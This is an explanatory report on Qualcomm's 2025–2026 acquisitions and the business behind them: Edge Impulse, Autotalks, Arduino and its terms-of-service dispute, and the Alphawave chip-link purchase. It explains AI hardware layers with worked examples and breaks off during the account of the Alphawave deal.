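# Qualcomm's 2025–2026 acquisitions and where Modular fits

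## Qualcomm's business in 2025 and the parts of an AI computing system

Qualcomm is an American chip designer based in San Diego. It was incorporated in 1985 and grew along with the mobile phone industry. Most of its revenue comes from selling chips to phone makers, and much of its profit comes from licensing wireless patents. In 2025 and 2026, it expanded well beyond that business by buying companies that make developer tools, small circuit boards, car radios, links between chips, server processors and AI software. The largest purchase was Modular, whose software runs the same AI model on chips from different makers.

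At its investor day in June 2026, Qualcomm (2026) described its goal as "Full-Stack AI Platforms, from Edge to Cloud". The edge means computing on or near the device in use, such as a phone, car, camera or factory machine, and the cloud means computing in remote data centers. How much the acquisitions help Qualcomm reach this goal depends on where its money comes from now and which parts an AI system needs.

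### Chips, licenses and a small data-center unit

Qualcomm's chip segment, QCT (Qualcomm CDMA Technologies), sells chips and their system software for phones, cars and the "internet of things" (IoT), which includes consumer electronics, industrial devices and networking equipment. The licensing segment, QTL, charges other companies to use Qualcomm's patents in wireless products. Another segment, QSI, holds investments in other companies and had no revenue in fiscal 2025.

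The Data Center business was not part of any of these. Qualcomm's *Segment Information*, a note to the fiscal 2025 accounts, lists it and a unit that does government work among the "nonreportable" segments, which are too small to need figures of their own. Together the nonreportable segments took in $192 million that year, less than half a percent of Qualcomm's revenue. Data Center moved into QCT at the start of fiscal 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Qualcomm Inc Earnings*, a summary of the November 2026 earnings call. QCT's revenue from then on will therefore not be directly comparable with earlier years.

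Qualcomm's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in September, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*), so fiscal 2026 ended on September 27, 2026. The fiscal 2025 figures below come from Qualcomm's published results (Qualcomm, 2025), and the fiscal 2026 figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *高通发布2026财年四季度财报，汽车业务单季营收增 89%* (2026). "Other" is the remainder after the main lines.

| Revenue, $ million | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
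|---|---|---|---|
| Handset chips | 27,793 | 24,072 | −13% |
| Automotive chips | 3,957 | 6,004 | +52% |
| IoT chips | 6,617 | 7,132 | +8% |
| Patent licenses (QTL) | 5,582 | 5,556 | about 0% |
| Other, including Data Center | 335 | 356 | |
| Total | 44,284 | 43,120 | −3% |

Handset chips brought in 63% of Qualcomm's revenue in fiscal 2025 and 56% in fiscal 2026. Qualcomm depends on phones more than those figures show, because phone makers also pay much of its licensing revenue. Apple, Huawei and Transsion, the companies that renewed long-term licenses in 2026, are all phone makers. Counting all licensing as phone revenue, which somewhat overstates the share, raises it to 75% in fiscal 2025 and 69% in fiscal 2026. Licensing makes up a larger share of profit than of revenue. In fiscal 2025 it earned 72 cents of pre-tax profit per dollar of revenue, compared with 30 cents for chips, and produced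 about a quarter of the two segments' combined profit.

Qualcomm's revenue also comes mostly from a few customers. Companies headquartered in China, home to large Android phone makers, accounted for 46% of fiscal 2025 revenue. Those headquartered in the United States, where Apple is based, accounted for 24%, and those in South Korea, where Samsung is based, accounted for 21%.

Qualcomm's revenue from cars and IoT grew by about $2.6 billion in fiscal 2026, but its revenue from handset chips fell by $3.7 billion. Net income rose 146% to $13.6 billion, mostly because Qualcomm booked a $5.7 billion tax charge in fiscal 2025 and reversed it as a gain in fiscal 2026. By the company's own adjusted measure, profit fell 15%.

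### Why handset revenue fell

In February, Qualcomm (2026) reported record revenue of $12.3 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on December 28, 2025. In July, Qualcomm (2026) reported that handset revenue in the June quarter was 20% lower than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported a 26% year-over-year drop in the September quarter, to $5.137 billion.

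One cause was a shortage of memory chips. On the February call, Qualcomm's managers warned that memory makers were moving factory capacity away from DRAM, the ordinary memory that phones use, to serve AI data centers (LSEG, *Q1 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). Phone makers then faced higher memory prices and could not always get enough. Some large customers cut their production plans and used up chips they already had in stock. Others raised phone prices, which reduced demand (Wheatley, *The chips are down*, 2026). Qualcomm estimated that the handset market shrank by a low- to mid-teens percentage from 2025 to 2026 (AlphaSense). Qualcomm also earned less from the phones that were built. On the July call, finance chief Akash Palkhiwala said that makers of expensive phones were saving money by choosing a lesser chip from the premium range, or last year's (LSEG, *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc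 Earnings Call*, 2026).

The other cause is that Apple, which for years bought Qualcomm's modems, the chips that connect a phone to the mobile network, now designs its own. Apple already uses them in some phones, and Qualcomm expects it to rely mainly on them. Qualcomm had planned to supply modems for 20% of the iPhones launched in the fall of 2026, but in July Palkhiwala said the share would be "materially lower" because Qualcomm was short of supply. Under the renewed patent license, Apple will keep paying QTL even as its chip orders disappear.

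Qualcomm has not said how much of the decline came from memory prices and how much from Apple. Palkhiwala said he expected growth outside handsets in fiscal 2027 to replace all of Apple's fiscal 2026 chip purchases. The company forecasts that growth at more than 60%, on a base of roughly $13 billion, so as a rough estimate, Apple's orders were probably around $8 billion, or a third of handset revenue. Management also said that sales to Chinese phone makers bottomed out in the June quarter and have grown since. If so, the sales lost because of memory prices may recover, but Qualcomm does not expect Apple's orders to return.

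### The layers of an AI computing system

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with whatever the user types. Training sets the weights. Most of Qualcomm's AI products do inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers.

The outermost part of an AI computing system is the machine, which is either a device, such as a phone or a car's computer, or a server. A server is a computer built for a rack in a data center. Operators of very large data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

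Every machine has a general-purpose processor, or CPU, which runs the operating system and applications and directs the other parts. A CPU can carry out a fixed set of basic commands, called its instruction set. The British company Arm licenses one instruction set for a fee. Another, RISC-V, is an open standard that anyone may use.

AI arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which accelerators do faster than CPUs. The common accelerators are GPUs, which run many calculations in parallel, and NPUs, which are built specifically for neural networks. A company that buys enough accelerators can order custom silicon, also called an ASIC, which is a chip that a firm like Qualcomm designs for one customer or one task.

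Memory holds the model's weights and the conversation so far. Its speed matters as much as its size, as the arithmetic below shows. Phones use low-power DRAM. Many data-center accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of DRAM placed right beside the processor. Its production drew factory capacity away from phone memory.

When a job is too large for one chip, several chips share it and must exchange data. Circuits called SerDes (serializer/deserializer) turn parallel data into a fast serial stream and back, so the data can travel over few wires. The longer connections between racks often use light in glass fiber.

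The software stack is the software between the model and the chip. A compiler translates code into instructions for a particular chip. The heaviest calculations run on an accelerator as kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers often tune kernels by hand for each new chip, which is slow and expensive. Serving software receives users' requests, groups them and assigns them to accelerators. Much existing AI code depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, so a competitor with a good chip still has to persuade customers to move that code.

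Engineers use developer tools before all of this. These are programs and test boards for collecting data, training or shrinking a model, and checking that it works on the intended device.

### One request on a phone

Suppose someone asks a chatbot app to shorten an email, and the app runs a small model on the phone itself. Earlier, a developer shrank the model to, say, 3 billion weights at 4 bits each, and a compiler translated it for the phone's NPU. The weights take up 1.5 gigabytes of memory.

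The CPU runs the app and splits the email into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The NPU then processes all the email's tokens together. This step, called prefill, requires a lot of calculation. In the next step, decode, the NPU produces the answer one token at a time and must read all 1.5 gigabytes of weights again for each new token. Memory in a recent high-end phone delivers roughly 80 gigabytes a second, which limits decode to about 53 tokens a second (80 ÷ 1.5), however fast the NPU can multiply. The CPU turns the tokens back into text, and the app displays it.

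No data left the phone, and the computation hardly used links between chips because the CPU, GPU and NPU are on a single Qualcomm chip and share the same memory. In 2025 Qualcomm already sold all the processors involved, but it did not make the memory.

### The same request in a data center

A larger model gives a better answer but does not fit on a phone. To use a larger model, the phone sends the email through its modem to a data center, where a server's CPU checks the user's account and splits the text into tokens. Serving software groups the request with other users' requests.

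Take a model of 400 billion weights at 8 bits each, or 400 gigabytes. The operator spreads it over eight accelerators with 50 gigabytes apiece. If each reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, one pass over the weights takes 12.5 thousandths of a second, for a ceiling of 80 tokens a second. A single accelerator at that speed, even with room for the whole model, would manage 10. (Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, which raises all of these numbers.)

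Dividing the work among accelerators adds communication. Each accelerator calculates only part of every intermediate result, so they must combine their parts before continuing. In one common method, they do this twice in each of the model's successive stages. A model with 100 stages therefore needs 200 exchanges per token, which leaves about 60 millionths of a second for each exchange and the calculation before it. Slow links would leave expensive accelerators idle during these exchanges.

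Grouping requests makes the service economically viable because one pass over the weights can yield a token for each of dozens of users, whereas the phone does all that reading for one person. Some operators also run prefill and decode on different machines, because prefill needs fast calculation and decode needs fast memory. According to AlphaSense, customers have shown interest in using Qualcomm's upcoming AI250 accelerator for decode. If the chatbot acts as an agent, searching the web or running programs before it answers, CPUs do much of that extra work.

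Functions that share one chip in a phone are separate products in a data center, and Qualcomm had few of those products in 2025. It sold accelerator cards for servers but no server CPU. On the July 2026 call, chief executive Cristiano Amon gave a schedule for adding data center products: connectivity in fiscal 2026, custom silicon and AI accelerators in fiscal 2027, and server CPUs in fiscal 2028.

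Several of the purchases supply parts for the products on that schedule, and others serve developers and carmakers at the edge. Jim Carroll, editor of the trade publication *Converge! Network Digest*, reported the Modular agreement on June 24, 2026, and the purchase has since closed. The table also includes two supply agreements, one with SpaceX and one with Amazon that Qualcomm (2026) announced on September 8. Dates are announcement dates unless otherwise noted.

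| Date | Company | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Edge Impulse | Developer tools |
| June 2025 (closing) | Autotalks | Device: radio chips for cars |
| June 2025; closed December 2025 | Alphawave Semi | Links between chips |
| October 2025 | Arduino | Device boards and developer tools |
| December 2025 | Ventana Micro Systems | Processor |
| June 24, 2026; closed July 28, 2026 | Modular | Compiler and serving software |
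| September 8, 2026 | Amazon (customer) | Custom accelerators and links |
| November 4, 2026 | SpaceX (customer) | Outside the AI layers: chips for mobile base stations |

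## Edge Impulse, Arduino, Autotalks and smaller purchases for devices and cars

Qualcomm's first purchases in this run were in edge computing, where it already sold processors but mostly to very large buyers. Two customers accounted for 44% of its revenue in the nine months to June 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). An engineer at a pump manufacturer, or a student building a robot, buys few chips and needs tools, sample boards and working examples. Qualcomm had already bought Foundries.io in 2024 as an earlier step in this direction. According to NAND Research's *Qualcomm acquires Arduino*, Foundries.io supplies secure versions of the Linux operating system and a way to update devices remotely.

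### Edge Impulse and models that fit on a sensor

In March 2025, Qualcomm (2025) announced an agreement to buy Edge Impulse, whose online platform helps engineers build AI models for small devices. More than 170,000 developers used it, with chips from many makers. The companies did not disclose the price. SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm acquires edge AI development startup Edge Impulse* (2025) reported that Edge Impulse, based in San Jose, California, had raised $54 million from investors.

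Suppose a manufacturer wants its pumps to detect their own worn bearings. Each pump has a microcontroller, which is a complete but very small computer on one chip. This one has 256 kilobytes of permanent memory for programs and 64 kilobytes of working memory. (All the sizes in this example are illustrative.)

The engineer first collects data from a sensor that measures a test pump's vibration in three directions, 1,000 times a second. The engineer records an hour with a good bearing, an hour with a worn one and an hour with the pump loose on its mount. At 2 bytes each, the readings take up about 65 megabytes, far more than the microcontroller can hold, so the device sends them to Edge Impulse's servers as it takes them.

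Next, the engineer labels the recordings and cuts them into 5,400 two-second pieces. The engineer has to keep some data for testing, preferably from a second pump, because a model can score well just by learning the quirks of one machine. Each piece contains 6,000 readings. A standard calculation, the Fourier transform, reduces them to the strength of the vibration at 64 frequencies in each direction, or 192 numbers. A worn bearing tends to show up as extra vibration at particular frequencies.

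The servers then train a small neural network on those numbers. It has two inner layers, of 128 and 64 units, and outputs one score for each of the three conditions. The network has about 33,000 weights. If it took the 6,000 raw readings as input instead, the first layer alone would need 768,000 weights, which would not fit on this chip even at one byte each.

After training, each weight takes up 4 bytes, so the model is 133 kilobytes. The pump's program already fills 150 of the 256 kilobytes, leaving 106. The engineer therefore compresses the model by quantization, which rounds every weight to one of 256 evenly spaced values so that each weight fits in one byte. If the values are 0.005 apart, for example, a weight of 0.3127 becomes 0.315. The model shrinks to 33 kilobytes and fits, along with perhaps 30 kilobytes of code to run it. Rounding can change some of the model's answers, so the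 engineer runs the test again.

Finally, the platform exports the model as code. The engineer compiles it into the pump's program and copies the result to the microcontroller over a cable. The microcontroller then keeps the latest two seconds of readings, 12 kilobytes, in its working memory and checks them for signs of wear. It needs to send a message only when something is wrong. Sending the raw readings to a data center would mean transmitting more than 500 megabytes per pump per day.

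This model is about 45,000 times smaller than the phone model that shortened an email in the earlier example. At this size, the engineer spends most of the effort collecting good data and fitting the model into memory. Qualcomm already had AI Hub, a service for adapting models to its own processors. Edge Impulse added the earlier steps, from data collection through training, and a way to monitor models after they are installed. According to ABI Research's *Edge Impulse Acquisition Offers Qualcomm Significant Opportunities*, the purchase was also meant to bring Edge Impulse's developers closer to Dragonwing, the line of industrial processors that Qualcomm had launched two weeks earlier.

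Those developers may not buy Qualcomm's chips, since Edge Impulse also lets them build for other makers' hardware. At the time of the announcement, it supported only two Dragonwing processors. Qualcomm expected the connection with AI Hub to make models run up to four times faster on its chips, but it did not say which models it meant or what it was comparing them with.

Qualcomm completed its purchase of Edge Impulse. Edge Impulse's *Privacy policy* describes the company as wholly owned by Qualcomm Technologies, Qualcomm's main operating subsidiary, and by October 2025 Qualcomm listed it among its completed acquisitions. Edge Impulse's tools have since become part of the software for Arduino's new boards.

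### MovianAI

On April 1, 2025, Qualcomm (2025) announced that it had acquired MovianAI, a Vietnamese company that was formerly the generative AI division of VinAI, a research firm in the Vingroup conglomerate. *Qualcomm acquires Vingroup's AI subsidiary Movian AI* (Viet Hung, 2025) reports that Vingroup transferred its entire 65% stake, again for an undisclosed price. MovianAI had been a separate company only since late November 2024.

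Qualcomm was mainly buying researchers. Hung Bui, VinAI's founder and a former Google DeepMind scientist, joined Qualcomm as part of the deal. The team works on models that generate text and images, whereas Edge Impulse's users mostly build models that classify sensor data. Qualcomm planned to use the team's work in phones, PCs and cars but named no specific product, so outsiders can't easily trace what the team has contributed since.

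### Autotalks and radio links between cars

Autotalks, an Israeli company founded in 2008, designs chips for vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. A car with V2X exchanges short radio messages directly with other vehicles and with roadside equipment such as traffic lights.

Suppose a car brakes hard in front of a truck, and the truck hides it from the driver behind. Cameras and most other sensors on the rear car cannot detect it either. With V2X, the braking car broadcasts its position, speed and direction, typically ten times a second, to any equipped vehicle within a few hundred meters. The rear car's computer compares that message with its own course and warns the driver. At 100 kilometers an hour, a warning two seconds earlier gives the driver about 55 more meters to stop.

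The warning works only if both cars have the equipment and their radios use the same standard. The two standards are DSRC, which developed from Wi-Fi, and C-V2X, which developed from mobile phone network technology. A radio built for one cannot decode signals from the other. Autotalks sells chips that handle both, so a carmaker can use one supplier in countries that have chosen different standards.

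Qualcomm's first attempt to buy Autotalks, announced in May 2023, failed because Qualcomm was already a large maker of V2X chips. Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Ends Autotalks Deal Over Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2024) reported that the merger would have combined two of the biggest companies in the market, and that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and authorities in the European Union, Britain and Israel were investigating it. Carmakers would have had one fewer independent supplier competing for their business.

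Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its formal inquiry on February 27, 2024, with a first decision due by April 25, according to its case page, *Qualcomm Incorporated / Autotalks Ltd merger inquiry*. Qualcomm abandoned the acquisition in March, blaming a "lack of regulatory approvals in a timely manner" in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Qualcomm abandons bid to acquire Autotalks amid regulatory hurdles*. The FTC gave a more substantive reason, saying its staff had been concerned that the deal might harm competition in V2X chips and related products, and called the outcome a win for car buyers. No court ruled on the FTC's concern, and the CMA had not finished the first stage of its review when Qualcomm withdrew.

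Fourteen months later, on June 5, 2025, Qualcomm completed a second deal to buy Autotalks (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Qualcomm completes Autotalks acquisition a year after global antitrust scrutiny*). In its announcement, Qualcomm (2025) did not mention the first attempt or explain why the deal could now go ahead. The two companies still made overlapping products, so the FTC's original concern about prices and choice may remain.

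The purchase filled a narrower gap for Qualcomm than Edge Impulse did. Qualcomm had been investing in V2X since 2017. Autotalks brought an experienced team, finished chips already approved for use in cars that covered both DSRC and C-V2X, and products for motorcycles and roadside equipment. Qualcomm said it would add the chips to Snapdragon Digital Chassis, its range of car electronics and software, and continue to support Autotalks' existing customers on both standards.

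These products were on the market before the purchase, so their continued sale is not evidence that the combination succeeded. The 52% growth in Qualcomm's automotive revenue in fiscal 2026 is not evidence either, because that revenue also includes dashboard computers, driver assistance and ordinary mobile connections, and Qualcomm does not publish V2X sales separately. Autotalks is only indirectly connected to AI. Its radios can give a car's driving software information that the car's own sensors miss, but they do not run the software.

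### Arduino and its boards

On October 7, 2025, Qualcomm (2025) announced an agreement to buy Arduino, an Italian company that makes circuit boards for students, hobbyists and engineers. A traditional Arduino board has a microcontroller and rows of connectors. The user writes a short program on a PC and sends it over a cable to the board, which then reads sensors or controls lights and motors. According to SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm acquires miniature computer maker Arduino* (2025), the boards cost under $100 and accept add-on boards, or "shields", with extra parts such as a GPS receiver. The companies did not disclose the price of this deal either.

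Arduino's designs are open source. The company publishes circuit diagrams for its boards and the source code of its programming tools, and others may study, change and reuse them, so competitors can sell compatible boards. In return, users have contributed two decades of free code, lessons and example projects, which are a large part of why beginners choose Arduino.

Qualcomm put Arduino's community at more than 33 million active users, almost 200 times as many developers as Edge Impulse had. GSMA Intelligence's *Qualcomm Acquires Arduino* gave 32 million. Both figures probably include many students and hobbyists who will never order chips in quantity. GSMA Intelligence also counted more than 30,000 business customers of Arduino's professional line, which is probably a better guide to how many could buy Qualcomm's industrial processors.

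### The UNO Q and VENTUNO Q

Arduino introduced the UNO Q, its first board with a Qualcomm processor, on the day of the announcement. The board has two processors, which the companies call a "dual brain". The larger one, a Dragonwing QRB2210, runs Linux and can handle a camera, a network connection and an AI model. Because Linux may briefly delay any program while it runs others, a microcontroller handles jobs that need exact timing, such as sending signals to a motor. In a sorting machine, for instance, the Qualcomm processor could recognize a damaged bottle, and the microcontroller could time the arm that pushes it off the belt.

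A new program, Arduino App Lab, lets users write code for both processors. It also connects to Edge Impulse, so users can train a model on their own recordings and run it on the board. This is the clearest case of two of Qualcomm's acquisitions working together in one product. The version with 2 gigabytes of memory cost about $44, with deliveries planned for late October 2025, according to Particle News' *Qualcomm to acquire Arduino, unveils Linux-ready Uno Q and App Lab*. The software developer and hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling notes that the previous UNO with Wi-Fi cost $27 (Geerling (2025), in *Qualcomm's buying Arduino*). Beginners with simple projects, such as blinking a light, gain little from the more expensive board.

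The UNO Q does not show that Qualcomm had to own Arduino, because the companies developed the board before the purchase and Qualcomm could have remained an ordinary supplier. The next board, the more powerful VENTUNO Q, is better evidence. Qualcomm (2026) announced it in March 2026 for robots and generative AI, and it went on sale in August. It pairs a Dragonwing IQ8 series processor with a microcontroller, according to the launch release, WebWire's *Arduino VENTUNO Q is Here*.

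The board sold out twice at its introductory price of $299, according to Arduino's *A letter to our community* (2026). Users had already built a vision system for production-line inspection, a service robot and a face-tracking robot arm, and some were running the video game *Skyrim* on the board. Arduino ended the introductory price in the same letter, dated October 19, because memory had become so expensive in the shortage that also hurt Qualcomm's phone business.

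Arduino did not say how many boards it had sold, so "sold out" could mean a few thousand or many more. It would have to sell about 240,000 VENTUNO Qs a year at $299 to increase Qualcomm's $7.1 billion of IoT revenue by 1%. Qualcomm's larger hope is that engineers who start with an Arduino board will later use the same processor in mass-produced products. Under an Arduino program to support this, companies such as SECO and Toradex are to sell industrial modules with the same type of processor as the VENTUNO Q, but the modules were not yet available at the August launch.

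### When the deal closed and what Arduino promised

Qualcomm's purchase of Arduino most likely closed between October 7 and late November 2025. It still needed regulatory approval in October, and Qualcomm's law firm DLA Piper (2025) did not say it had closed when publicizing its work on the deal on November 4. Later that month, It's FOSS's *Enshittification of Arduino Begins?* reported that Arduino's new privacy policy already described the company as wholly owned by Qualcomm Technologies, a description Arduino still uses. However, some coverage from late November, including Slashdot's *Arduino's New Terms of Service Worries Hobbyists Ahead of Qualcomm Acquisition* (2025), treated the deal as still pending.

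Arduino was to keep its brand, tools and mission and continue to support chips from several manufacturers. On *Have questions?*, a page for users, Arduino added that its circuit diagrams, code libraries and programming tools would stay open and that entry-level boards would remain central to its work. It was more careful about existing boards and commercial pricing, saying it expected no changes to the boards "at this time" and no "immediate" changes to the pricing.

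NAND Research argued that Qualcomm has a good reason to keep these promises. Engineers trust Arduino partly because it has not favored one chipmaker, so Qualcomm would damage what it bought by pushing its own chips too hard. I only partly agree, because Arduino can gradually favor Qualcomm's chips without breaking any promise. The record so far is mixed. Both of the new flagship boards use a Qualcomm main processor, but their microcontrollers come from STMicroelectronics, a competitor in industrial chips. In October 2026 Arduino also added a feature to its Nano Matter board, which uses a Silicon Labs chip. Qualcomm later made a similar promise of openness about Modular, where much more money was at stake.

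### The dispute over Arduino's terms of service

Arduino changed its terms of service and privacy policy soon after the announcement, and the reaction was hostile. In November 2025, Adafruit Industries, an American maker of open-source electronics, accused Arduino on LinkedIn of having "quietly pushed a sweeping rewrite" (quoted in FOSS Force, 2025). Adafruit has long worked with Arduino, but it also sells its own boards, so it has a commercial interest in which boards hobbyists buy.

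One objection was to a ban on reverse engineering. On November 21, Arduino (2025) replied that the ban covered only its cloud applications and that "anything that was open, stays open". This seems a good answer for the boards, because nobody needs to reverse-engineer a board whose circuit diagram is public, and the cloud service is a separate product.

Arduino's answer about users' own work was weaker. Critics complained that the terms gave the company permanent rights over whatever people upload, so that it, and possibly Qualcomm, could republish, change or sell their projects. Arduino replied that users still own what they publish, but the critics were worried about the permanent license, which users can grant while keeping ownership. Arduino said it needed permission to use the content for features such as collaboration and cloud services, but did not say why that permission should be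 permanent.

Critics also objected to a clause that bars people from using the platform to look for patent infringement by Arduino or its partners. Arduino confirmed that the clause was meant to stop outsiders from using the platform to prepare patent claims against the company and its community. The clause may well protect small developers, but it also protects Qualcomm, which earns more than $5 billion a year from its own patents.

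The most fundamental disagreement was about AI. Arduino's rules prohibit some uses of its AI products, including military use and creating facial recognition databases, and allow the company to monitor accounts for compliance. The terms also allowed monitoring for "administering and managing Arduino's business", which could cover almost anything. Limor Fried, Adafruit's founder, told the journalist David Cassel that real open-source licenses do not restrict how people use the code (Cassel, in *Adafruit*). She accepted that Arduino should respond to clear evidence of crime but wanted any monitoring to be narrow and clearly explained.

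Arduino defended itself by saying that the AI features are optional and that the rules encourage safe use. If the rules apply only to a separate online service, Fried's argument about licenses is much weaker, since a company can set conditions for its own service. App Lab complicates this because Qualcomm calls it an open-source platform, while Arduino gave it as an example of where the new AI features appear. A user could reasonably wonder which set of rules applies to a model they build there. Arduino could settle much of this by stating exactly what the open-source license covers and what the AI rules cover.

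Arduino also said that the acquisition did not change how it handled user data. That is hard to reconcile with its privacy policy, which allows it to share account information with other companies in the Qualcomm group. Demand for the VENTUNO Q suggests that the dispute did not put off all of Arduino's customers. It is weaker evidence about teachers and volunteer programmers, whose work made the platform popular and who may not want a $299 board.

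### Purchases in 2026

Qualcomm bought seven smaller businesses in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 and recorded a combined purchase price of $1.1 billion. It did not name them in its quarterly filing but said most of the deals were meant to support its chip segment, including its effort to rely less on phones. Arduino is probably one of the seven, given when that deal closed.

Evertiq's *Qualcomm to acquire PickNik to advance open robotics ecosystem* (2026) reported that Qualcomm agreed in September 2026 to buy PickNik, a robotics software company. PickNik is known for its work on MoveIt, an open-source program that calculates how a robot arm should bend each joint to reach an object without hitting anything. The VENTUNO Q can already run a vision model and send signals to motors, and software like PickNik's plans the movements between those two steps. The announcement covered only an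 agreement, so PickNik does not yet count as a completed purchase.

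## Alphawave and the links between chips

While Qualcomm was buying tools and boards for small devices, it was negotiating to buy Alphawave Semi, whose circuits carry data between the chips in a data center. Qualcomm completed the purchase in December 2025 for $2.3 billion and put Alphawave's chief executive, Tony Pialis, in charge of its data-center business.

### Why accelerators wait for data

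As in the earlier data-center example, an accelerator sits idle while it waits for weights from its memory or partial results from other accelerators.

At the June 2026 investor day, Pialis named three bottlenecks in AI data centers: memory, software and the links between chips. According to Qualcomm's *Investor Day 2026 Transcript* (2026), he said the need for links doubles every two years along with computing power. Memory limits add to that need because they force operators to spread large models over several accelerators.

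Qualcomm (2026) illustrated the memory problem with a slide on which AI models grew 240-fold every two years while the memory of AI hardware only doubled. The chart is dated, since it stops in 2022, and it comes from Ayar Labs, which sells optical links. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights in 2022 would have had 57,600 trillion by 2026, and no known model comes close. But Pialis's argument depends only on the weaker claim that the best models are too large for one accelerator, which is still true.

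### How SerDes sends data over a few wires

Wires inside a chip are microscopic, so designers move data over many of them at once. Suppose 128 wires each carry 1.75 gigabits a second, for a total of 224 gigabits a second. Running all 128 to another chip would take up too much space at the chip's edge, and bits that left together would arrive at slightly different times. SerDes circuits instead combine the 128 streams into one and send it over a single pair of wires, called a lane.

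At these speeds, most designs use PAM4, which has four voltage levels instead of two. Each level stands for two bits (00, 01, 10 or 11), so a 224-gigabit lane sends 112 billion symbols a second. Each symbol lasts about 9 trillionths of a second. The signal travels less than 2 millimeters along a cable in that time, so a one-meter cable holds more than 500 symbols at once.

Copper weakens fast-changing signals and smears each symbol into its neighbors. Four levels are also closer together than two, so it takes less noise to turn one into another. A signal processor in the receiver estimates the cable's distortion and corrects for it. The receiver also has to recover the timing from the signal itself, because no separate wire carries a clock. It uses extra bits from the sender to fix most of the remaining errors.

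These corrections use power and get harder as speed or distance increases. A good SerDes design is therefore difficult to copy, even though its basic job is simple.

### Chiplets, cables and light

The shortest links connect chiplets, which are small dies (pieces of silicon) joined in one package. If factory defects ruin 5% of dies of a certain size, they would ruin about 19% of dies four times as large, because all four quarters have to be good. A manufacturer can reduce this waste by making four small dies, testing them and joining only the ones that work. It can also use the newest and most expensive process only for the chiplets that do the calculating, and an older one for the rest.

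The chiplets must then exchange data almost as easily as parts of a single chip. Their links span only millimeters, so the circuits can be simple and use very little power. Longer distances need different technology, as Qualcomm's slides show:

| Link | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Die-to-die | Millimeters | Between chiplets in one package |
| PAM4 over copper cable | Meters | Within a rack or between racks |
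| PAM4 over optical fiber | Up to 2 kilometers | Across a data center |
| "Coherent-lite" over optical fiber | Up to 20 kilometers | Between buildings |

Light weakens far less in glass than electrical signals do in copper. In an ordinary optical link, a server sends an electrical signal to a small plug-in module. An optical digital signal processor (DSP) in the module cleans up the signal, and other parts convert it into changes in a laser beam's brightness. The module at the far end turns the light back into an electrical signal, and its DSP recovers the bits.

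Coherent links also use the phase of the light, the position of its waves. Qualcomm's version has 16 combinations of brightness and phase, so each symbol carries four bits instead of two. Telecom companies have long used full coherent systems over hundreds of kilometers. The "lite" version is simpler and cheaper, for shorter distances. Pialis expects data centers to need it even for links inside the building once PAM4 reaches its limits.

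Another approach, co-packaged optics, puts the parts that convert electrical signals to light in the same package as the processor. The electrical signal then crosses millimeters of copper instead of a whole circuit board, which saves power. However, a fault inside the package may mean replacing the processor too, whereas a technician can replace a faulty plug-in module in minutes.

### Moving a model at two speeds

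Copying the 400-gigabyte model in the earlier data-center example from a storage server to another server means sending 3,200 gigabits. Over a single link, this would take 4 seconds at 800 gigabits per second (3,200 ÷ 800) and 2 seconds at 1.6 terabits per second. Real copies take longer because links also carry addresses and other overhead, and the storage may be slower than the link.

Saving two seconds matters little if the operator loads the model once a day. The faster link helps more with the exchanges between accelerators while the model answers. In the earlier example, eight accelerators share the model and make 200 exchanges per token. The ceiling of 80 tokens a second leaves out the time these exchanges take, because it is based only on the 12.5 milliseconds the accelerators need to read the weights.

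Suppose they serve 50 users at once, and each user's intermediate result is 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes. That makes 1.6 megabytes per exchange for all users. In a common method of combining the results, each of the eight accelerators sends 1.75 times that amount, or 2.8 megabytes. If each has one link and does nothing else during an exchange, the times are as follows:

| | 800-gigabit link | 1.6-terabit link |
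|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 28 microseconds | 14 microseconds |
| 200 exchanges | 5.6 milliseconds | 2.8 milliseconds |
| Exchanges plus reading the weights | 18.1 milliseconds | 15.3 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for each user | 55 | 65 |

Doubling the link speed increases the output of the same accelerators by only about 18%, because reading the weights takes as long as before. The example leaves out the small fixed delay on each message, which a faster link may not reduce. The gain could be smaller in practice, because large accelerators often have many lanes side by side and good software can overlap exchanges with calculation. It would be larger with more users or slower links.

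### What Alphawave sold

Alphawave was founded in 2017, according to Converge Digest, and Pialis was a co-founder. The company had headquarters in London and Toronto, according to ITPro's *Qualcomm completes $2.4 billion Alphawave Semi acquisition*, and its shares traded in London.

Part of Alphawave's business was licensing designs. A company developing its own accelerator or network chip can license a finished SerDes design and include it in the chip. The licensor needs no factory or inventory, but it earns only a small part of the chip's sale price.

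Alphawave also designed custom silicon, which brings in more money per customer but takes more work. Customers can hand over a project as a written specification, a description of the chip's logic, a list of its circuits and connections, or a finished layout ready for the factory. The earlier they hand it over, the more work the supplier does. Qualcomm now accepts projects at all four stages.

The third part was connectivity products, which were finished chips such as the DSPs in optical modules and high-speed copper cables. Alphawave also sold chiplets, which let a customer add a link to its package without designing one.

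This range made Alphawave useful to a company that wanted to enter the data-center market quickly. Its much larger American competitors, Broadcom and Marvell, also sell both links and custom chips, and Alphawave had less money than they did. When the purchase closed, it had $51 million in cash and $278 million in convertible bonds, a form of debt that the lender can exchange for shares. Those figures date from eight months after Qualcomm's first announcement, so they are only a rough guide to Alphawave's finances before the bid. Still, a company in that position would have struggled to fund a new generation of chips every two years or so.

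### From possible offer to completion

Qualcomm announced on April 1, 2025 that it might make an offer for Alphawave. British takeover rules then gave it 28 days to make a firm offer or walk away, unless the takeover authority extended the deadline at Alphawave's request. Qualcomm lists five extensions, the last on June 5, and a firm offer on June 9. It also lists binding commitments to support the deal from five directors, including Pialis, and seven other shareholders.

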